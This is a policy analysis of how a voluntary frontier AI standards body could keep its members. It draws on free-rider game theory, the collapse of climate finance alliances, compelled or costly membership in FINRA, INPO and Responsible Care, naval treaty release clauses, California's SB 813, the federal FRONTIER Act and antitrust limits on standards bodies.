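A company can benefit from some of a safety body's work without joining it. If members' precautions prevent a disaster that would have turned the public against AI, every developer gains. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this as a classic free-rider problem, in which one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bear most of the cost. Each developer would then prefer to stay outside while the others take precautions.

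In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied the same problem among countries that share a resource and have no court or government to enforce a treaty between them. He found that such treaties can do little good when many countries are involved.

The UN's food agency, FAO, published a worked version of one of his models. Each of N identical countries decides how much pollution to cut, and receives a net benefit of

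wQ − cq²/2,

where q is its own cut, Q is the total cut by all countries, w is the value of each unit to each country, and c determines how fast costs rise. A country acting alone cuts w/c. The members of a treaty take one another's benefits into account, so in a treaty of k countries each member cuts k times as much. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

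A country that leaves goes back to the smaller cut, and the remaining members also cut less because they stop counting its benefits. Measured in units of w²/c, the country saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs and loses 2(k − 1) in benefits. It therefore stays only if

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2,

which is true for treaties of up to three countries. In a treaty of five, a country that leaves saves 12 and loses 8. In a treaty of three, it saves 4 and loses 4.

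In FAO's example of ten countries, three sign a treaty and earn 4,600 each, while the seven that don't sign earn 6,200 each. Together the ten earn 57,200, compared with 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 if they all cooperated.

The limit of three depends on the model's assumptions that countries are identical, that each extra unit of pollution cut is worth the same, and that a country that leaves expects no others to follow. FAO's summary shows that with other cost and benefit curves, membership can range from no countries to all of them. But treaties with many members form mainly when cooperation would achieve little. Later research has relaxed the assumption that countries are identical. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, cites one model in which large agreements can last, but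 only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good.

Differences in size matter for AI because a few developers are much larger than the rest. In a similar model, *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) finds that a country gains by joining only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. If the same rule applied to three developers with sizes of 50, 30 and 20, the smallest would stay out because the other two add up to 80, more than twice its size. The two larger ones would still cooperate. The analogy is loose, since a developer's size does not determine its costs and benefits the way a country's population does, but it suggests that founders should expect smaller developers to be more tempted to free-ride.

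A frontier AI body would probably provide both kinds of benefit. It could discourage free-riding by reserving some benefits, such as its compliance mark or testing tools, for members. Warnings about attacks would be a poor choice to restrict, because non-members' users need protection too.

### Three climate finance alliances

Several alliances of financial firms have lost members in waves since 2023. Members promised to reduce the emissions linked to their insurance, lending or investments, and were free to leave. The UN Environment Programme, which convened the insurers' alliance, said a company could withdraw "at any point in time and for any reason".

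| Alliance | Members at or near the peak | Rules loosened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | 30 | July 2023 | Closed in April 2024 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Nearly 150 | April 2025 | Closed in October 2025 |
| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | More than 325 | October 2025 | Relaunched in February 2026 with more than 250 |

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which began in July 2021, published a protocol in January 2023 that gave members until the end of July to announce emissions targets for 2030. Munich Re left in March, citing "material antitrust risks", according to Intelligent Insurer, and Zurich and Hannover Re left in April. After these departures and the addition of one new member, the alliance had 28 members. On 15 May the attorneys general of 23 Republican-led American states sent a letter threatening legal action. Dyson (2023), writing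 for S&P Global, counted 17 members on 30 May.

By early July 2023, the UN climate alliance for insurers had 12 members. UNEP then announced that members no longer had to set or publish targets (Wilkes, 2023, *UN Climate Alliance Scraps Emissions Rules for Insurers After Exodus*). On 25 April 2024, UNEP closed the alliance and replaced it with a forum that also consults regulators, researchers and civil society groups (UNEP, 2024).

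The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, began losing members after Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left in early December, and the other five of the six largest American banks had left by early January. The Deep Dive's *World's Largest Banking Climate Alliance Suspends Operations After Mass Exodus* (2025) describes how departures later spread to Japan, Australia and Europe.

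In April 2025 the remaining members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to loosen its rules, so that they could align their targets with limiting warming to well below 2°C instead of 1.5°C. HSBC left in July and Barclays in August. Later in August the alliance suspended its work and asked members to vote on its future. On 3 October it announced that they had chosen to end the membership organisation and keep its guidance as a public framework, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). Reports of the April and October votes don't include tallies.

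The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, founded in December 2020, lost Vanguard in 2022 and BlackRock in January 2025. Days after BlackRock left, the initiative suspended its activities. It also removed the list of signatories and their targets from its website, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In October 2025 it stopped asking members to commit to net-zero emissions by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). It resumed in February with signatories that set their own targets independently.

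### Political pressure, legal threats and the rules themselves

Legal threats had the clearest effect on the insurers. Three members left in the six weeks before the attorneys general sent their letter, and 11 left in the two weeks after it. But the letter objected to the alliance's joint targets, which were due at the end of July, so the timing alone doesn't show whether members left because of the legal threat or the rule requiring targets. AXA, which had chaired the alliance, published its first emissions targets for its insurance business about a month after leaving, and Mapfre and the Japanese insurer MS&AD kept their net-zero goals. These companies seem to have objected less to having targets than to belonging to a group that required them.

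Politics better explains when the banks left. The first large banks left a month after the election, four months before the alliance loosened its rules. Legal risk probably contributed, since some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). BlackRock also cited legal inquiries from public officials when it left the asset managers' initiative (SDG News). Political and legal pressure are hard to separate here because both came from elected officials.

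Some departures look more like the chain reaction in the five-developer example. *Insurers Look to Loosen UN Climate Alliance Rules After Member Exodus* (Wilkes, 2023) reports that insurers with little American business also left. Canada's Beneva called the American political debate a distraction, while Insurance Australia Group gave no reason. The Spanish insurer Grupo Catalana Occidente mentioned the earlier departures in its statement. But a threat to many members at once can produce the same pattern without any of them reacting to the others. The cases suggest that earlier departures encouraged later ones, but they don't show how many.

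Loosening the rules did little to keep insurers and banks as members. The remaining insurers hoped that dropping the targets would "steady the ship" and make it easier for former members to return. Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose* puts the alliance's membership at 11 at the last count, so few insurers left after the change, but the alliance also did little before it closed. Insurance Australia Group later joined the forum that replaced it. Dyson (2024) found that Munich Re, Swiss Re, AXA, Allianz and Zurich were not among the forum's founding participants. The banks also loosened their rules, but HSBC and Barclays still left, and the change drove out Triodos, a Dutch bank that wanted stricter rules.

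The asset managers are the best evidence that looser rules can help, because their relaunched group had about three quarters as many signatories as the earlier one. Some of them would presumably have signed the old commitment too. BlackRock did not return, and Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026) reports that T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management signed only through their European and British entities.

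Loosening the rules only reduces the burden of following them. A company that is mainly worried about the political or legal risk of belonging might still leave even if the body removed every requirement. An AI standards body facing departures should therefore find out whether its members are worried about compliance or about membership itself before it weakens a safety rule to keep them.

### Exit and voice

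In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a member can respond to a decision it dislikes. It can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change the decision, which he called voice. Loyalty makes members slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality, and would have argued hardest for improvement, are often the first to leave when quality falls.

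Triodos's chief economist, Stegeman (2025), wrote in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* that the bank left in direct response to the majority's vote to lower the alliance's ambition. Triodos could still criticise the remaining members in public, but the alliance now had one fewer vote for strict targets in any later decision.

Losing one careful member can matter much more in a small body than in a large one. In a body of six with a three-quarters rule, two careful members can stop the others from weakening a safety rule. If one of them resigns in protest, the number of votes required falls from five to four, and the other four members can then pass the change. To prevent this, the charter could keep the requirement at five votes for a year after any departure, which would give the remaining careful member a veto during that time.

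The Net-Zero Banking Alliance loosened its rules after the largest American banks had left, even though a body that loses its least committed members should become more willing to adopt strict rules. One explanation is that the remaining banks did not want to bear costs that their departed competitors had dropped. Another is that some of the remaining banks threatened to leave. Hirschman argued that voice is more effective when backed by a credible threat of exit, so a reluctant member may have the most influence just before it leaves.

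He also pointed out that nobody can fully leave a public good. A family that moves its children to a private school still lives among people who went to the public one. Similarly, a careful developer that resigns from a weak safety body remains exposed to any disaster the remaining members cause. It may do more good by staying to vote against further loosening, even if its membership lends the body some undeserved credibility.

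### How far the climate cases apply to AI

The insurers' alliance lost one of its 30 members when Munich Re left. If one of the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI withdrew, the body would lose a third of its founders and perhaps a larger share of the most capable models. The others could not make up for this by testing their own models more carefully, because a single reckless developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. With climate targets, one company's extra cuts can offset another's emissions, because a tonne of carbon has the same effect whoever emits it.

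Small groups also have advantages. Barrett's pessimistic conclusion was about large groups, and in the simplest version of his model three identical members can cooperate fully. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds that violations are easier to observe among a few laboratories, although the laboratories still have to negotiate and verify each deal.

Developers may also restrain themselves if they fear a disaster that would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster beyond that point is constant, two firms that are level with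 safety research would rather stay there together than race together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the yearly rate of disaster, g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' maximum speed, and α − β is the yearly rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race. If racing would increase profits by 20% a year and safety research moved at half the maximum speed, λ would have to be at least 10% a year.

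Firms that would prefer to restrain themselves together may still race if they don't expect each other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when the risk is low and both restrain themselves when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simpler game where players must always be safe or always be unsafe. With that game's payoffs, both being safe is stable only if the maximum risk of disaster is at least about 52%, and both being unsafe remains stable up to about 92%. The exact numbers have little bearing on real companies. But if the real risk lies in the middle range, one member's departure could do more damage than that member's share of the membership suggests, because the others could conclude that the race has resumed.

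AI companies are also less varied than the climate alliances' members, which leaves them more exposed to a political shock. The asset managers' initiative could restart partly because many of its members were outside the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, so a hostile administration or a lawsuit could give all three a reason to leave at the same time. Admitting developers from other countries would reduce that risk but make agreement harder.

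### Clauses that release members when others leave

A developer may be willing to join only if its duties end when a major competitor leaves or when a rival outside the body gets far ahead. Some companies already have such exceptions in their own policies. A shared clause would go further by releasing every member at once.

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. If the founders of an AI standards body want a minimum membership, they should state it in the charter, along with what happens if membership falls below it.

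The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s included several clauses under which one member's departure changed the obligations of the others. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers, and if any of them gave notice to end it, the treaty would end for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without Japan in 1936, and included clauses in case Japan built larger ships. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches unless every party to the Washington treaty accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. In 1938, when Japan would not disclose the size of its new battleships, the three countries used another clause to raise the maximum displacement from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact secretly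 building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. These clauses let the three countries respond to Japan and still limit one another, though much less strictly.

A clause that ends the whole agreement when any member leaves can in theory discourage departures, but the threat is hard to believe. Grabisch and colleagues describe models in which all countries cooperate because any departure would destroy the treaty. In FAO's ten-country example, each country earns 20,000 if all cooperate and only 3,800 if the treaty collapses, so none would want to cause a collapse. But if one country left and the other nine carried on, the country that left would earn 32,600 and each of the nine would still earn 16,600. The nine would therefore have a strong reason to ignore the clause or sign a new treaty.

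Partial relief is easier to believe because the remaining members would want to use it. In the five-developer example, the fourth developer leaves after the fifth because its cost of 9 exceeds its benefit of 8. A clause that reduced each remaining member's cost by 1 after a departure would keep all four, if their memberships were still worth as much to one another. To minimise the loss of safety, the clause should relax duties that put members at a competitive disadvantage, such as a limit on how fast they develop new models. Members should still have to test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, since these duties are no less useful when a rival is reckless.

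How quickly the remaining members can respond to a departure also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging AI agreements between countries partly by how much defecting first would increase a country's chance of winning the race. A clause that promptly released the remaining members from their commitments would reduce that advantage. But a false alarm could also release them, and each might then accelerate because it saw the others accelerating.

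A clause that lets members end a slowdown when a rival races ahead therefore needs reliable evidence that the rival has done so. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The body would have little access to an outsider's unreleased models, so members could easily exaggerate how far ahead it was. The clause should require evaluators who don't work for a member to confirm that the outsider has released a model that passes a named capability test and lacks comparable safeguards. Confirmation would sometimes come too late to stop the outsider from gaining a lead, but if rumours were enough, any member could end a slowdown by spreading one.

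A departure is easier to verify, but members could still abuse the clause. Two developers that wanted to end a slowdown could arrange for one to resign so that the other was released. The charter could discourage this by keeping the departing company bound during its notice period and delaying any relief until that period ends. The relief could expire after 90 days unless the members and the independent directors both voted to renew it.

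## What makes leaving costly

A brokerage firm can resign from FINRA by letter, but it then generally has to stop trading securities for the public, so only a firm that is closing or changing its business is likely to resign. Other bodies keep their members even though membership isn't legally required, because a company that left could lose its insurance, customers or reputation.

### The legal duty to join FINRA

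The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a registered broker from trading most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokerage firms. The main exception is for firms that trade only on exchanges they belong to, which is little help to a firm with retail customers. A firm that resigns can still move into a related business. Some become investment advisers, which the SEC or the states regulate directly and which don't have to join FINRA.

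When Congress authorised FINRA's predecessor in 1938, it made membership optional for securities firms but allowed the association to forbid its members from giving non-members better terms than they gave the public. Non-members therefore couldn't get the discounts that dealers gave one another on newly issued securities. The SEC supervised non-members itself from the 1960s until 1983, when Congress made them join.

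The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would have no such statute, so a developer that resigned could keep selling its models. The remaining members could agree to refuse it favourable terms, as the brokers did, but without an exemption from Congress they would risk breaking competition law. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. An AI body would therefore probably need new legislation to have the power over its members that FINRA has.

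Courts also get involved when a firm cannot operate without membership. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the court thought a private body probably could not do that without government review. A voluntary AI body can expel a member more freely because expulsion does much less damage.

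Even compulsory membership doesn't guarantee that members follow the rules. Kahn cites former FINRA enforcement chief Brad Bennett, who said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA had not applied its "restricted" label for high-risk firms to anyone in the first year it had that power, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it.

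### Insurance and peer pressure in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. No law requires membership, but every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States belongs. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant about every two years, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

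Operators insure their plants against damage mainly through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own together. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry about $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a site after an accident, or as much as private insurers generally offer if that is less. An operator that left INPO would have to find another insurer for this very large risk, or it could not lawfully run its plant.

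INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the operators' chief executives at an annual meeting. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the executives learn where each company ranks. The companies have a financial reason to care about one another's plants, because federal law makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

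This pressure can reach a company's top executives. In 1987 regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. Early the next year, INPO sharply criticised the management of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company's chairman then retired and its president resigned. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO has twice disclosed its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

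*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation, and describes industry consortia as key to better safety in both. The comparison supports the idea that companies can police one another, but in both industries companies also need a government licence to operate. Rees called the nuclear regulator a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox add that INPO had few members and that regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete hard and don't need a licence.

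Aviation also shows that the prospect of losing a useful benefit may not keep a scheme going. US airlines run programmes in which employees report their own mistakes and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not punish them. The airline, the union and the agency take part by agreement, and any of them can withdraw. In 2008 the programme for American Airlines' pilots lapsed because the airline and the union could not agree on discipline, though both had found the safety reports valuable.

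### Customers who expect a mark

American film ratings are voluntary, and the studios' trade association runs them with the cinema owners' association. But many cinemas won't show an unrated film, so a filmmaker who wants a wide release has little choice but to get a rating. Filmmakers outside the studios' association can buy ratings too, so a studio could leave the association without losing access to those cinemas.

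Visa, Mastercard and other card networks agreed on a common security standard in 2004, and banks include it in their contracts to process shops' card payments. A shop that rejects the standard may face higher fees or lose the ability to take cards. Shops are not members who can resign, and giving up cards would cost most of them far more than following the standard. The arrangement works only because nearly all shops need the same few networks.

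### Reputation and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to rely on reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, created Responsible Care and made the programme a condition of membership.

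A company could therefore leave Responsible Care only by leaving the association. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the National Academies, observes that this loss is limited because companies get many of a trade association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. She found that codes like Responsible Care had emerged only in industries the public distrusted.

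Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had not expelled any.

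King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. They used the toxic release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year. A facility that emitted more than the estimate counted as a poor performer. To compare members with non-members, they combined the facilities' scores for each company.

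Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the faster improvement after 1990 came from non-members.

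King and Lenox attribute the result to missing sanctions. Without them, a poor performer can join to look like everyone else and then do little. Suppose following the rules costs a company 4 and losing its membership costs 10. The company complies only if its chance of being expelled for ignoring the rules is above 40%, because only then does the expected loss from expulsion exceed the cost of complying. If nobody is ever expelled, the company will join, stay and ignore the rules, even if losing its membership would cost 100. Making it costly to leave keeps companies in a body, but it improves their conduct only if the body is willing to expel or otherwise penalise them.

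The study is limited because it measured only toxic emissions, its models explained little of the variation between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But in a companion study they found that the programme reduced accidents by about 69%. Neighbours and journalists notice an explosion much sooner than a gradual release, so reputation may have influenced members most where outsiders could see the results. If AI developers respond similarly, the fear of bad publicity will do more to prevent public incidents than to improve tests whose results stay private.

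The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme in the 2000s. It required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems and began publishing data on their performance. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that a federal document credited his research with a direct role in improving the programme. The audits made it harder for a member to do nothing, but certification confirms only that a company has management procedures, not that it pollutes less.

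### Contracts and insurance for AI developers

A government can require its suppliers to undergo outside testing. Since November 2025 the US Department of Defense has been phasing in a rule requiring contractors to meet its cybersecurity standard, and many will need an independent assessment. A similar clause for AI could require a frontier model to pass named tests before an agency buys it. The clause would matter less to a developer that earns most of its money from consumers and private businesses.

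Government buyers may also want fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A standards body therefore could not rely on federal purchasing to keep members from leaving.

Cloud companies and chip makers could copy the card networks by supplying only developers that submit to outside testing. Most developers would struggle to replace the lost computing power. But Google, which helped plan SAFA, sells computing power to its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google cut off a company for leaving, outsiders would reasonably suspect a commercial motive, and competition authorities might object. Nvidia has more customers to influence, but its chief executive reportedly opposed the federal version of the plan. Developers with their own data centres,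 such as Meta, depend less on cloud companies. New conditions would probably not apply to existing contracts until renewal.

A neutral condition would be easier to defend. The supplier could require a current test report from any accredited evaluator, whether or not the developer joins SAFA. The contract should give the developer time to correct a failed test, since cutting off its computing power overnight could also disrupt its safety monitoring.

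Insurers could ask for the same report, but they have much less influence over AI developers than over nuclear operators. No general American rule requires a frontier developer to insure against catastrophic harm. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. An insurer whose losses are capped at $300 million has little reason to charge for the risk of a disaster costing billions.

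One early attempt to link insurance to standards is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025 that offers insurance for AI agents and audits against its own standard. Frontier developers could also form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, and agree to pay for one another's accidents. Each would then have a reason to examine the others' safeguards. However, a careless developer could decline the cover unless a law or its customers required it.

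### California's SB 813

A legislature can also give companies that accept outside checks an advantage in court. California considered this but largely decided against it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions of the bill. One draft gave developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-designated organisation had certified the model. Another replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under either draft, a developer that gave up certification would have lost valuable legal protection.

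The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither provision. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a company was audited under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts could probably have considered such an audit anyway, since American judges have long treated industry practice as relevant but not decisive evidence of reasonable care.

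SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organisations. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

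The law would do little to keep a developer in SAFA. Designated verifiers must not be controlled by the companies they assess, so SAFA would struggle to qualify as its founders' verifier if they controlled it. The agency could still identify SAFA's published standards as a suitable basis for audits, because it must consider the work of standards organisations. But a company that resigned could presumably hire an auditor to apply the same standards and present the result in court.

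### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would go much further. Its requirements rise with a developer's size.

| Developer | Threshold | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
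| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

A developer that violated the publication, audit or incident-reporting duties could face a penalty of up to $1 million per day. The licensed verifiers would also cover models that a very large developer uses only internally, which a condition on sales would not cover.

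Under the bill, a very large developer could easily switch verifiers but could not go without one, so outside assessment would be very hard to escape. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods. Competition could also lead a developer to look for the most lenient verifier. To discourage this, the government would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified posed more than an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

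SAFA would probably not get a licence, because applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry. If the bill passed, a developer could leave SAFA, hire a licensed verifier and remain within the law. To keep its members, SAFA would then have to offer something the verifiers did not, such as influence over future standards.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill appears not to have had a hearing by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and Lau, Frame and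 colleagues found it unclear what form their AI policy would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Whether costly exit protects large companies

A rule that puts companies at a disadvantage for leaving a body usually does the same to companies that never joined. If cloud companies served only SAFA's members, a new developer would have to accept rules written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before it could compete with them. Cohere's complaint about a "cartel" would then be much harder to dismiss.

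Fixed costs make the problem worse. A $2 million audit would cost 4% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, but only 0.04% for one with $5 billion. Large developers could afford ever more detailed requirements, and some might vote for them partly because their smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

Once developers of open models publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and run it, so the developers can't recall it or monitor how people use it. A standard written for models that companies keep on their own servers might require both recall and monitoring. The open-source board seats that Hassabis proposed would not stop the other members from adopting such a requirement by majority vote.

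Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer the complaint about size by exempting smaller companies from its heaviest duties. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said that not every developer "should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A private body could similarly base its testing fees on revenue. It could also let open developers meet a requirement by other means, such as by removing dangerous material from the training data instead of monitoring users.

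The better reply is to penalize companies for refusing the test rather than for leaving the body. A government buyer or a cloud company would accept a test report from a non-member on the same terms as one from a member. SAFA would lose some of its hold over companies that wanted to resign, but the public would keep most of the benefit because those companies would still have to submit to testing. If an open model failed because anyone could remove its safeguards and use it to help build a weapon, the test would be excluding it for the danger it poses, and its developer could not fairly call this protection for its competitors.

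The FRONTIER Act's size limits would also leave a gap, because the government could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. This would protect small companies from a gradual expansion of the rules. But training methods keep becoming more efficient, and if a small developer could one day build a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law before the bill's duties could apply to that developer.

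## Limits set by competition law

Developers who agree on safety rules are competitors agreeing on what they will sell and when. Such an agreement can break competition law even if every company joined by choice and believes in the rules. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The government can prosecute or sue, and customers or rivals who lose money can claim three times their losses. The legal threats against the climate alliances relied partly on the same kind of law.

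### Overall effects and automatic illegality

Nearly every business agreement restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply section 1 only to unreasonable restraints. They usually judge reasonableness by an agreement's overall effects, under a test called the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or keeping better products off the market. The defendants then explain how it helped competition, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive rule would have worked just as well. If that doesn't settle the matter, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

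Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers, or restricting output purely to suppress competition. Defendants in these cases can't argue that their agreement did more good than harm. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that the outcome for an agreement to slow AI development will depend on whether a court classifies it this way. It thinks a court would view companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

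Even under the rule of reason, only benefits to competition can justify a restriction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethics rule that stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a private group may not decide that competition itself is bad for the public. An AI standards body would therefore have to defend a safety test by its benefits to competition. It could argue that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves, and that a reliable test improves competition by letting them compare products.

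### *Allied Tube* and the packed vote

The leading case on voting in a standards body concerns tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code, which many American states and cities adopt as law with little change. Insurers and testing laboratories also rely on it. In 1980 the code approved steel tubing but not the plastic kind that the company Indian Head had begun to sell. Indian Head proposed adding plastic tubing to the 1981 edition. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then had to pass a vote at the association's annual meeting.

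Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel tubing, met with other steel companies to plan how to defeat the proposal. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees of divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and travel. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke about the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

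Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Indian Head then sued. The jury agreed that Allied Tube had broken no association rule, and found that it had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. But it also found that Allied Tube had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It set Indian Head's damages at $3.8 million, before trebling.

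American companies may generally lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law, even for laws that would hurt their competitors. Allied Tube argued that this protection covered its conduct because it was trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the protection did not cover a vote in a private association of market participants, at least for harm the code caused in the market independently of its adoption by governments. Allied Tube could have presented scientific evidence against plastic as forcefully as it liked, but it could not fill the meeting with voters who shared its commercial interest. The two dissenting justices feared that the decision would discourage companies from taking part in standards work.

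For an AI standards body, the jury's findings matter as much as the judgment. A developer that packs a vote can't escape liability by showing that it followed the charter or was worried about safety. The founders therefore have a legal as well as a political reason to balance the voting groups and close the list of voters early.

The body can also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), officials of a standards committee, including one who worked for a competitor, arranged a letter that cast doubt on the safety of Hydrolevel's boiler device. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though its governing board had not approved the letter. An AI body should be as careful about who issues its interpretations as about who votes on its standards.

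### Other clauses that can cause trouble

| Clause | What a challenger would argue | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A vote packed by one interest | Producers used the vote to keep out a rival's product | Balanced voting groups and written technical reasons |
| A threshold that lets incumbents exclude rivals | Members blocked a competitor that was qualified to join | Open membership on published criteria, with an appeal to people who don't compete with the applicant |
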